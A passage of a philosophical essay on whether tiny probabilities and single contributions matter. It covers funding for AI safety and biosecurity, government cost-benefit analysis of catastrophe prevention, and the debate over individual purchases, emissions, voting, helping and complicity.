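Coefficient Giving (2025), a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, now has budgets of this size. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016, Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based giving". It was willing to support work that was "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough, because it suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves.

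Coefficient Giving's updated *Hits-Based Giving* treats two $1 million grants as equally promising if one is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. But it warns that staff estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer the safer grant. The disappointments it lists include gene-drive research against malaria, which hasn't yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, which failed to win most of the funding it sought.

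A 10% chance is far above any threshold that discounters have proposed. A funder who makes 22 independent grants with those odds has about a 90% chance of at least one success, so the successes can be expected to make up for the failures. On the cautious figures, a $1 billion budget for AI safety has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and even a thousand such budgets with independent chances would together have only about a 1% chance of preventing one. If the risk from AI is 5% instead of 0.1%, each budget has a 1 in 2,000 chance, and a thousand of them have about a 39% chance. The venture-capital reasoning behind hits-based giving therefore supports AI safety spending much better if the risk is high. If the risk is low, the case for the spending depends on accepting expected value at very small probabilities.

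In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported commitments to AI safety and security of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. Spending on biosecurity had grown from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. The table applies the cautious figures, with linear returns, to some of the AI commitments:

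| Commitment | Amount | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| First grant for a mathematicians' AI safety institute | $10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Largest AI safety grant | $160 million | 1 in 625,000 |
| All AI safety commitments in 2025 | $351 million | 1 in 285,000 |
| Expected AI safety commitments in 2026 | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

Only the last of these exceeds Condorcet's threshold. A foundation that applied the threshold to each grant separately would reject every grant, even though the year's budget as a whole exceeds it. Coefficient avoids this because it maximizes expected value and doesn't discount. A foundation that did discount would have to decide on the budget first and then divide it up. Its trustees can do this because they control the whole budget, but they would still need a reason to count by the year rather than by the month or decade.

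These probabilities are Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, not Coefficient's. For goals such as reducing the risk of bioterrorism, Coefficient finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative, and relies more on intermediate goals and on ranking grants against each other. A typical grant in this area now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, rather than a majority vote. This speeds up decisions, but different officers may approve grants for incompatible reasons. Coefficient encourages some of this variety because it divides its money among several worldviews. An organization can act effectively without having a single view of how likely it is to succeed.

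### A research organization's bets

The $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of it depends on hiring and the researchers' computing needs. Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and says it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, its chief scientist Geoffrey Irving listed six initial research areas. He hopes for success in a few and doesn't expect to need it in all of them. Evidence that a popular method won't work could count as a success.

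Resolution gives no overall probability of success. The value of its portfolio depends on whether its bets could fail for the same reason. If six bets each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would succeed about 47% of the time. However, Resolution plans to use AI to automate much of its research and isn't confident that this will work in time. Suppose every bet needed the automation, which had a 20% chance of working, and each bet then had an independent 50% chance. Each bet would still have a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success would fall to about 20%.

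A successful bet would also prevent a catastrophe only if AI developers used the results and would have caused one without them. Resolution's chance of averting a catastrophe, which is the probability a discounter needs, is therefore lower than its chance of a research success.

Even a whole field's chance of success may be low. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought it "very unlikely" that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. "Very unlikely" could still mean a 1 in 100 chance, which is too high for a discounter to ignore but far below the 95% in the Asteroid case.

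### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis for governments

Governments control far more money than foundations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

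Shulman and Thornley propose measures that include prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect them to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.

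They price this benefit using the value of a statistical life, an estimate of what people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure used by the Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With their own best estimate of the reduction in risk, 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than five times the costs. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

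The estimate of 0.1 points is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The measures break even at about 0.06 points on their least favorable assumptions, which leaves little room for error, and at about 0.025 points on more standard ones. This margin matters because the best estimate of 0.5 points would require the measures to remove more than a quarter of the decade's total risk, which is a lot to expect from them.

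If the figure of 0.1 percentage points is right, probability discounting is no obstacle, since 1 in 1,000 is above even Buffon's threshold. The measures also come close to meeting Sugden's condition that cooperation should benefit everyone who contributes. They cost about $1,200 per American over the decade and, on the least favorable assumptions, give each American a benefit worth about $1,960. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. The 100,000 donors who gave $10,000 each got much less for their money. Taxes also oblige other people to pay, which can provide the assurance that voluntary donors lack.

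### Acting in a role and deciding to join

A voter can use the government's 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe for one decision but not for another. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election between a party that would fund these measures and one that wouldn't. The vote then has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, the same as a $10,000 gift to AI safety on the cautious figures.

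When choosing between the parties, the voter can ignore the 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election because it reduces the expected effect of both choices equally. The vote matters only if it decides the election, and then it determines whether the government spends the $400 billion. The voter can therefore reasonably weigh the government's 1 in 1,000 chance of success against the government's costs. But when deciding whether to vote at all, the voter has to compare voting with some other use of the time, and the 1 in 10 million doesn't reduce the value of an hour at a food bank.

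Voting still does well in that comparison for someone who maximizes expected value impartially, since a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving at least 5 billion people is worth at least half a life. It does badly for a purely selfish voter, because the measures bring the average American a net gain of about $750, and a 1 in 10 million chance of that is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. A discounter who rounds 1 in 10 million down to zero also has no reason to go to the polls, but once there could still decide how to vote by supposing that the vote will count.

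The same distinction applies inside any organization. A person acting in a role chooses among the organization's options, and their limited influence over its decision affects all of those options equally. But someone deciding whether to join or donate is comparing the organization with something outside it, so the size of their own contribution matters. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets is in this second position, since giving $10,000 to a foundation doesn't give them a vote on how it spends its $1 billion.

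Employees face both kinds of decision. Resolution hopes to have between 40 and 80 staff within two years. Suppose it has 60 staff and a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Each employee's equal share is 1 in 60,000, which passes Condorcet's threshold. But if the next-best applicant would do the job 90% as well, taking the job raises the chance of success by only about 1 in 600,000, which doesn't pass. A new employee may also leave useful work behind. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its hiring may worsen the shortage for other organizations.

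Irving thinks about career choices the same way. He thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits. He says it would probably be bad if all of them moved to government, "but that's not the actual calculation." His reason is that governments and nonprofits have fewer safety researchers, and one more would contribute more there.

Once a researcher has joined Resolution, they can choose between two experiments by asking which would increase Resolution's chance of success more. They don't have to reconsider every day whether to distribute malaria nets instead, partly because they have agreed to do the job and their colleagues are relying on them. Those are good reasons to keep working, but they don't increase the researcher's own chance of preventing a catastrophe or settle whether to stay for another five years.

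Roles can also limit which values a person acts on. Shulman and Thornley argue that people who care greatly about the long-term future should commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, even if their private convictions would justify far greater sacrifices. Voters would reject a government that imposed those sacrifices. An official who keeps this commitment uses the government's probability and its valuation of lives, and doesn't multiply the 1 in 1,000 by 10^14 future people.

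Small donors have no comparable role in a foundation's decisions, and its staff don't advise them as if they did. In a Coefficient Giving list of suggestions for individual donors, Alexander Berger compares the marginal opportunities at GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, with Coefficient's own. A small gift may add even less than its size suggests when a large funder is involved. Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder, and if it gave less because other people gave, their gifts would in effect pay for whatever Coefficient funded instead.

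### Organizations as members of larger groups

Even a large foundation is a small part of philanthropy. Coefficient describes Good Ventures as "a tiny fraction of what’s possible in philanthropy today". On the cautious figures, $1 billion still falls short of Buffon's threshold, so a foundation of that size that applied the threshold would be in the same position as the single donor. It could pass the threshold only by counting what other foundations give, and to justify this it would need one of the arguments the donor needed.

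Governments face a similar problem for a different reason. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their least favorable assumptions, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country shouldn't pay for it alone. If another country with the same benefits paid half, each would spend $500 billion and come out $146 billion ahead. The United States holds back because it leaves out the benefits to foreigners, not because it ignores a small probability. Worldwide, the measure would save at least 5 million lives in expectation. A government could therefore justify it by agreeing to share the cost with other countries or by giving some weight to lives abroad.

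No organization makes decisions for every government and AI company. But Irving thinks slowing down AI development might take the agreement of fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and the leaders of a few countries. There are few enough of them to set up a joint decision procedure, and any one of them could do far more to bring about an agreement than a donor with $10,000.

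## Do single emissions and purchases make an expected difference?

A donor with $10,000 has no say over a foundation's budget or a treaty, so the case for giving depends on what one small contribution does. Philosophers have debated this in most detail for everyday acts that do harm when many people perform them. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, considered driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He argued that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. Global warming harms people through storms, floods, droughts and heat waves, and he thought nobody could trace any of these to one drive.

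A shopper can likewise argue that buying one chicken makes no difference. If everyone stopped buying chicken, farms would raise billions fewer birds a year, but the bird on the shelf is already dead and the butcher won't notice one sale more or less. This is the causal inefficacy problem again, applied to harms people cause together.

### One purchase in twenty-five

Peter Singer replied in 1980 that a small chance of a large effect can matter as much as a small effect that is certain. Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan later defended the same reply, most fully in Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Twenty-four purchases out of 25 have no effect, and the other one causes a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase theirs will be should expect it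 to cause 1/25 × 25 = 1 more bird to be raised and killed. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because if the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, the expected number of extra birds is 1/T × T, which is still 1.

Kagan then corrects the claim that only the 25th customer makes a difference. If 67 people buy chickens today, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have for 66, so no customer made a difference, not even the 50th. But if exactly 50 people buy chickens, each of them made a difference, because the butcher wouldn't have ordered the second crate if any one of them had stayed away. So a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If the total is equally likely to leave any remainder when divided by 25, the chance of this is again 1 in 25.

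The calculation therefore assumes that orders keep pace with sales and that the shopper has no special information about the total. Kagan accepts that it fails if the shopper has such information. A shopper who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens today could buy the 67th without adding to the harm. The moral conclusion also requires that a bird's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, and that people should go by expected value.

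Singer and Norcross used larger numbers, which both said were guesses. Singer supposed every 10,000 vegetarians might save 100,000 birds a year, so one more vegetarian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving them all, or ten birds in expectation. Norcross supposed the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up their 25 chickens a year, which gives each person the same chance of saving 250,000 birds.

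### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually do have information that makes the chance much smaller. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and his neighbor burns the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. A purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase to add one shirt in expectation. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy shirts is about 1 in 82 billion, so one purchase adds about 0.00000006 shirts in expectation.

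Budolfson thinks real supply chains work similarly. Some meat always goes out of date in lockers and on shelves, and this buffer can absorb one sale more or less. He says the buffers needn't be as large as Richard's if people can rely on one at every stage. He adds that many American ranchers set their herd size mostly by their capital, land and feed costs, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle would hardly affect how many they raise.

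Isaacs, Lerner and Russell give the best reply in *Counting Your Chickens* (2022). They agree with Budolfson about Richard's customers but deny that people who buy chicken are in the same position. They start from the premise that large changes in demand affect farms. On one economic estimate, farms raise about 760,000 more chickens for every extra million that people set out to buy. The number is below a million because the extra demand raises the price, which puts some other buyers off.

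They then ask what a single shopper should expect. Suppose, to keep it simple, that Americans will buy between 9 and 10 billion chickens this year and that every total in that range is equally likely. One more purchase raises the total from some unknown number n to n + 1. Averaged over all the possible values of n, the effects of the steps add up to the whole difference between the two ends of the range, so the expected effect of one purchase is:

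(birds raised if people buy 10 billion − birds raised if they buy 9 billion) / 1 billion

It doesn't matter where the triggers lie or how far apart they are. The range needn't be so wide either. For a shopper who is 95% sure that the total will be within 20 million of 9.6 billion, Isaacs and colleagues calculate an expected effect of at least 0.68 birds per purchase. This result doesn't apply to Richard's customers, because they can predict his sales well enough to know that one more purchase won't reach the trigger, but nobody can predict national chicken consumption that precisely.

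Waste alone doesn't change the result. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell still orders one fewer when it expects to sell one fewer. The loss of information along a long supply chain doesn't help Budolfson either. If each stage passed on only a tenth of the changes in demand, the chain would weaken the effect of a million purchases by the same proportion as the effect of one. Since a million purchases clearly affect farms, the chain can't be losing nearly all the changes in demand.

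This argument is convincing for chicken, but it depends on evidence about the market as well as arithmetic. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail if, for instance, a government bought and destroyed surplus meat to keep prices high.

### When the whole group would fail

Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, adds that a shopper can use buffers as an excuse only while other people's consumption stays predictable. Someone who is thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons has reason to suspect that others are too, so they can't be sure the triggers will remain far away.

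Chappell also argues that buffers seldom make the right choice for each person conflict with the right choice for the willing people as a group. Suppose a farm will close a shed only if 3,000 customers stop buying. If only 500 people would ever stop for moral reasons, all 500 together would achieve nothing, so a moral theory that implies each of them shouldn't bother is correct about this case. If 10,000 people might stop, nobody can be confident that fewer than 3,000 will, so each person has a real chance of making the difference.

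The case of 10,000 is less secure, because it depends on people being unsure what the others will do. If each knows that the others will keep buying, they are in the same position as Whiff and Poof when neither pushes.

Chappell's test is useful for existential risk because it separates two kinds of futility. If everyone willing to work on a problem could achieve nothing together, taking a collective perspective gives none of them a reason to try. But in the Asteroid case, the crews fail only because each rounds its own chance to zero.

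### Drops of water

The argument about crates works only if there is a point at which one more act changes the outcome, and some harms seem to have no such point. Kagan adapts an example of Parfit's in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch adds too little current for the victim to notice, but all of them together cause terrible pain. Kagan concedes that if such a case were possible, expected value couldn't condemn flipping a switch, but he argues that it is impossible. With no switches on, the victim says he isn't in pain, and with a thousand on, he says he is. His answer has to change somewhere, so at least one switch must make a difference he can feel.

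Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011. As Barnett explains in *No Free Lunch*, she distinguishes two readings of his argument and rejects both. If the argument is about the pain itself, she objects that Kagan is treating a sorites paradox as a proof. Pulling out one hair never seems to make a man bald, although pulling out all of them does, and not everyone concludes that one particular hair must make the difference. If the argument is about the victim's answers, Kagan has to assume that a change in those answers always reflects a change in what the victim feels, and Nefsky sees no reason to accept that.

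Barnett defends Kagan's conclusion in a way that avoids both problems. Barnett imagines 10,000 thirsty travelers on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the lowest step holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to 10,000 drops, or a full pint, at the top. Suppose the traveler on the lowest step moves to the top and everyone else moves down one, leaving the canteens where they are. If a single drop never affects anybody's suffering, the others suffer no more than before and she suffers much less, so total suffering falls. But there is still one traveler on every step, so if they all experience thirst in the same way, the total can't have changed. A single drop must therefore sometimes affect someone's suffering.

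The staircase also suggests how much a drop matters. If suffering can be added up, the 9,999 losses of one drop must together equal the woman's gain, so the average loss is 1/9,999 of that gain, which is all an expected value calculation needs. Nefsky could deny that suffering is precise enough to add up, but Barnett's main conclusion requires only that substantially relieving one person's suffering, without affecting anyone else's, reduces the total.

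### The Sunday drive

Estimates of the harm from one person's emissions are rough but well above zero. State of the Planet (2021), a Columbia University news site, reports a calculation by Bressler that every 4,434 metric tons of carbon dioxide added to the 2020 level of emissions will cause one death by 2100 through its effect on temperature. That is what 3.5 Americans or 146 Nigerians emit in a lifetime. By this calculation, an American's lifetime emissions cause about 0.29 deaths, and those of an average person worldwide cause 0.08. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world's response to climate change is very weak, and by about half a year if it is moderately strong.

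On Bressler's figure, a Sunday drive that emits 14 kilograms causes about 1/317,000 of a death in expectation, if each kilogram does the average amount of harm. Budolfson doubts that a single drive has any such effect. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, reports his argument that other people never stop emitting, so if your drive takes the atmosphere over some dangerous threshold, they would have done so an imperceptible moment later.

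In *Against Denialism*, Broome (2019) argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. Part of his case is that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance now leads to completely different weather in a few decades. A single drive might cause a typhoon that kills people, or prevent one. Nefsky objects that such random effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. She sees more promise in the possibility that global emissions will one day peak and decline. If the peak coincided exactly with a threshold, every earlier drive would have made a difference, but she considers such a coincidence highly unlikely.

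A single drive is unlikely to make a difference, but Kagan's argument already allows for that. His shoppers make a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Similarly, drivers make a difference only if humanity's final total of emissions is just past a threshold. Suppose the thresholds are a billion tons apart and the final total is equally likely to fall anywhere between two of them. A 14-kilogram drive then has a 1 in 71 billion chance of taking the total past a threshold. On Bressler's figure, a billion tons cause about 226,000 deaths, so the expected number of deaths from the drive is 226,000 divided by 71 billion, which is again about 1/317,000.

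Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, argues that Broome's reasoning would make far too many acts wrong. People breathe out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so if any expected harm were enough to make an act wrong, they ought to skip a breath whenever they could. Staying at home would also be wrong, because it changes the weather. Neither objection seems decisive. Plants recently took the carbon in a breath out of the air. Bakshi thinks Broome can't appeal to this, but expected harm depends on how much carbon an act adds on balance, and breathing adds almost none. Staying at home changes the weather without adding the carbon that makes harm more likely than benefit.

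Bakshi's criticism of Broome's numbers is harder to answer. Broome measures the expected harm of a drive by the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by one extra ton. In one model Bakshi discusses, economists calculate it by comparing two futures whose emissions differ by a billion tons and dividing the difference in damage by a billion. Someone who thinks that only large amounts do harm can accept that the billion tons do this damage but deny that each ton does a billionth of it. To justify the division, Broome needs something like the argument about chicken, that a person who doesn't know what the total will be should expect to have the average effect. This is plausible for carbon, since nobody can predict humanity's total emissions to within a billion tons. Bakshi concludes instead that no solution that considers only individuals will work.

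Even if a drive does expected harm, the amount may be small. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, cites Broome's estimate that a drive in an SUV does $1 of harm, and argues that the true figure is lower because other people may burn the fuel if you don't. If firms must buy emission permits from a fixed supply, for example, driving less frees permits for other firms, which then emit the same amount.

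Nefsky argues that expected value gives implausible results however large or small the expected harm of a single drive is. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, an expected value calculation has to treat them alike. Either the harm is too small to count against Lavish's drives, or it is large enough to make Green's rare trip wrong. Nefsky, who has argued elsewhere that people can help without making a difference, wants a view that permits Green's trip but condemns how Lavish lives.

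Donors face a similar problem, because expected value alone doesn't excuse someone who has already given generously from giving more. If $10,000 for AI safety saves 10,000 lives in expectation, the next $10,000 does almost as much good. Kant's imperfect duty is too permissive, since it permits Green's hike but also permits a donor to give nothing to prevent catastrophes.

### Where extinction differs

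Kagan's reasoning gives people who maximize expected value a reason to fund existential risk work without thinking of themselves as part of a group. Suppose an organization hires one researcher for every $200,000 it raises. A gift of $10,000 can't pay for a researcher, but a donor who doesn't know how close the organization is to its next hire has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering one, so the gift pays for a twentieth of a researcher in expectation. This helps to justify estimating the effect of $10,000 by scaling down the effect of $1 billion, as Greaves and MacAskill did.

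The objections carry over as well. An organization with large reserves may hire the same number of people with or without the gift, though a donor can try to check. Nefsky's doubts about vague thresholds are less of a problem, because it is usually much clearer whether humanity has survived than whether someone is in slightly more pain.

The table compares the examples, with the cautious figures for AI safety in the last row. For the drive, it shows how the chance depends on whether more carbon causes deaths one at a time or in large steps:

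| Act | Chance of being decisive | What depends on it | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a chicken, in crates of 25 | 1 in 25 | 25 birds | 1 bird |
| Giving up chicken, on Norcross's guess | 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 birds a year | 25 birds a year |
| A Sunday drive, one death at a time | 1 in 317,000 | 1 death | 0.000003 deaths |
| A Sunday drive, thresholds a billion tons apart | 1 in 71 billion | 226,000 deaths | 0.000003 deaths |
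| Giving $10,000 to AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 10^14 lives | 10,000 lives |

The donor is far less likely to be decisive than a shopper, and less likely than a driver unless climate harm comes in very large steps. But the gift still has by far the largest expected effect on human lives.

Another difference matters more for groups. The harm from emissions grows with the amount emitted, whereas extinction either happens or doesn't. If a million Americans halved their lifetime emissions, they would prevent about 145,000 deaths on Bressler's figure, and could be fairly confident of preventing many even if that figure is somewhat wrong. So a single driver has only a tiny chance of doing good, but a large group of drivers is almost certain to do some. By contrast, 100,000 donors who each gave $10,000 to AI safety would still have a 99.999% chance of preventing no catastrophe.

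None of this persuades someone who discounts tiny probabilities. Bakshi mentions that such a person could reject Broome's argument, and cites Monton, although Monton's own threshold is low enough that even a 1 in 71 billion chance would count. Condorcet's threshold is higher, so someone who applies it to one drive at a time can ignore a 1 in 317,000 chance of causing a death. They can do this for every drive, even if they emit as much carbon as an American does in a lifetime, which is roughly 90,000 drives' worth and causes 0.29 deaths in expectation. Parfit warned about this mistake in his example of the reactor components.

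A driver can correct this error by judging a lifetime of their own emissions together, without considering anybody else. Those emissions cause an expected 0.29 deaths. If the deaths come one at a time, the chance of causing one is too high for anyone who discounts small probabilities to ignore. Adding up a lifetime of donations isn't enough for a donor. Giving $10,000 every year for 40 years lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 250 million, which is well below Condorcet's threshold, so the donor has to count what other people give to get above it.

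## Helping and taking part without making a difference

Counting what other people give doesn't by itself provide a reason to add to it. Julia Nefsky proposed one in 2017, arguing that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome would be the same without it. She rejects Kagan's argument that some single act must cross a threshold.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, had already illustrated the idea with that year's American election. Many people who wanted Hillary Clinton to win thought voting for her would make some small progress towards that. Nefsky doubted they were imagining a win by one vote. They had another kind of progress in mind, and she thinks they were right about something.

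Nefsky's main example comes from Parfit. Ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst, and 10,000 people nearby have a pint of water each. These people can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. One pint gives each man about one extra drop, which seems too little for anyone to feel, but if most people pour in their pints, the men will get relief.

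On Nefsky's account, pouring in a pint could help if the outcome is still open, the outcome depends partly on whether enough people act, and it is not yet settled whether enough of them will. Some contributions fail this test even though they are part of the cause. In an example that Fanciullo retells in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, a driver sees that a parking meter has enough money to last until six, when parking becomes free, but adds more anyway. The police see that the meter runs past six and don't write a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason they don't, but it doesn't help, because the driver was never going to get a ticket for paying too little.

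On this account, contributors can cite a much larger probability. A vote in an American presidential election might have a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. But as Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) point out in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, the vote has a 50% chance of helping if the better candidate has an even chance of winning.

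Nefsky thinks the resulting duty is imperfect in Kant's sense. People should avoid driving and flying on enough occasions, but they don't have to do so every time they can, so you can't tell from one Sunday drive whether someone has done their part. This gives her the verdicts she wanted about Ms. Green and Ms. Lavish. A donor would likewise have to give enough over the years, though it is hard to say how much that is.

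### Machines and slippery floors

Fanciullo doubts that this kind of helping has any point. In his first case, a machine, rather than other people, will add either 9,999 pints of water or none. Your pint will give each man one drop, either on top of 9,999 others or alone. Adding it seems pointless, even though the men may or may not get relief, and if they don't, a lack of water could be the reason.

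Nefsky could reply that machines don't act, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether enough people act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to add a pint as a person would be. It would be odd if your pint could help alongside people but not alongside machines. He then supposes that everyone on Earth except you will die without enough water. This reply would still imply that you have no reason to add your pint.

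In another case, the others don't intend to give anything, but they are on a slippery floor and will probably spill their pints into the cart. Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives you as much reason to join them as to join willing givers. He finds this implausible, and tentatively suggests that what matters is whether the others are willing to contribute if enough people are. This would bring the account close to Regan's. In a later paper, *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, Fanciullo proposes solving the problem by making it true that each person's act would make a difference.

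The slippery floor objection is weaker, since someone who cares about the thirsty men needn't care why there is water in the cart. The single machine objection is more damaging. The machine's 9,999 pints arrive together or not at all, so the cart can't end up just short of what the men need. If that is why adding a pint seems pointless, the reason to add one in the original example may depend on the chance of making a difference.

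Asker (2023) raises another difficulty. Nefsky's conditions refer to a type of act but don't specify the type. If it is "adding water", someone who adds a single drop meets the conditions, just as someone who adds a pint does, even though 10,000 single drops would relieve nobody. The account then doesn't tie the reason to act closely enough to the acts that would end the men's suffering. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky allows that there can be some reason to add even a molecule, as long as the reason to add a pint is much stronger. This answer is sensible, but it requires a way to measure how much an act helps.

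### Taking part in what a group does

Other philosophers have looked for a reason that doesn't depend on helping. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people act together when each intends to do their part in a joint project, and that each is then an author of what they do together. Suppose we are having a picnic, and you spread the blanket over a bed of flowers while I fetch the drinks. Kutz thinks I owe the gardener some response, such as an apology, even though I did nothing wrong.

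Deriving a reason to act from this is harder. Nefsky observes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that I can be accountable for the flowers without having done anything I ought not to have done. Kutz recognizes that many harms come from people with no joint project, such as drivers. His account fits donors to a common fund better than drivers, because the donors have a joint project.

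Nefsky thinks that accounts like this face a dilemma. If pouring in a pint counts as doing my part because it helps the men, the account must explain how it helps. If it counts only because it expresses solidarity, I could keep my water and hold up a banner instead. She makes the same objection to appeals to fairness, which earlier seemed the best way for a Kantian to explain why a donor should do their share. It is hard to see why fairness would require a useless contribution.

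Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren tried to avoid the dilemma in 2020. On their view, you take part in what a group does if you add to whatever produces the result, such as the water in the cart, and you need no particular intention. Nefsky answers with a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Three walkers want to feed two starving hikers. One has a $5 bill, one has a $10 bill and the third has a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth. The third walker would add to the money in the machine, but it is hard to believe that this gives them a moral reason to put in the quarter. The view also makes it too easy to take part, since it counts a donor who adds $1 to a fund as taking part just as much as one who adds $10,000.

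In 2022 Wieland revised the view so that the reason to take part grows stronger as the group becomes more likely to bring about the result. This would let a donor use the group's probability of success directly. But Nefsky points out that the reason would then be strongest when success is certain. If Bill Gates had installed a machine certain to fill the cart whatever anyone did, people would have more reason to add their pints than if the men's relief depended on those pints. In the Asteroid case, a crew would likewise have the strongest reason to fire when all the others were firing, even though its shot would then add the least.

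Complicity raises the same problem for consumers. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, imagines a national retailer that sells a million dresses made by child slaves each year and would stop only if sales fell below 10,000, so a single purchase makes no difference. Katz argues that the buyer still contributes to the wrongdoing, just as each of 10,000 people who throw rocks at a man contributes to his death when ten rocks would have killed him. If contributing required making a difference, shoppers could avoid complicity by buying from the giant retailer instead of a small trader who uses slaves. But the buyer's contribution is tiny, and Katz concludes that appealing to complicity doesn't solve this problem or show that such purchases are usually wrong overall.

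Complicity is a better reason to avoid creating existential risk than to fund protection against it. Someone who helps a laboratory make a deadly virus contributes to the risk, but someone who buys malaria nets instead of funding vaccines doesn't.

### How strong the reason is

Most of this debate is about whether people have any reason to contribute that outweighs their own convenience. Nye and colleagues think it is more important to compare one joint effort with another, as a donor must when choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. They defend a proportionality requirement, which says that the strength of a reason to contribute must be proportional to the contribution's expected benefits, whether the reason comes from virtue, fairness or helping.

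One of their cases involves two poisoned people and three rescuers with one dart of antidote each. The first victim needs one dart to survive and the second needs two. The other two rescuers have just fired, one at each victim, so you should obviously fire at the second. But your dart is all the antidote the first victim needs and only half of what the second needs. If the size of your part in causing a rescue were what mattered, you should fire at the first.

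Nefsky has expressed sympathy for the view that the reason to help is stronger when more is at stake, when the act plays a larger part in the cause, and when the chance of success is closer to 50%. Nye and colleagues test these factors with a worker who can help unionize either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organizers, and three people will volunteer if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance. The night shift needs four, and the worker has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join. On either shift, the worker would be one of four organizers with an even chance of success. But the worker can make a difference only on the night shift, because the day shift will have either enough organizers without them or too few even with them. Nefsky's factors, as Nye and colleagues interpret them, give no reason to prefer the night shift.

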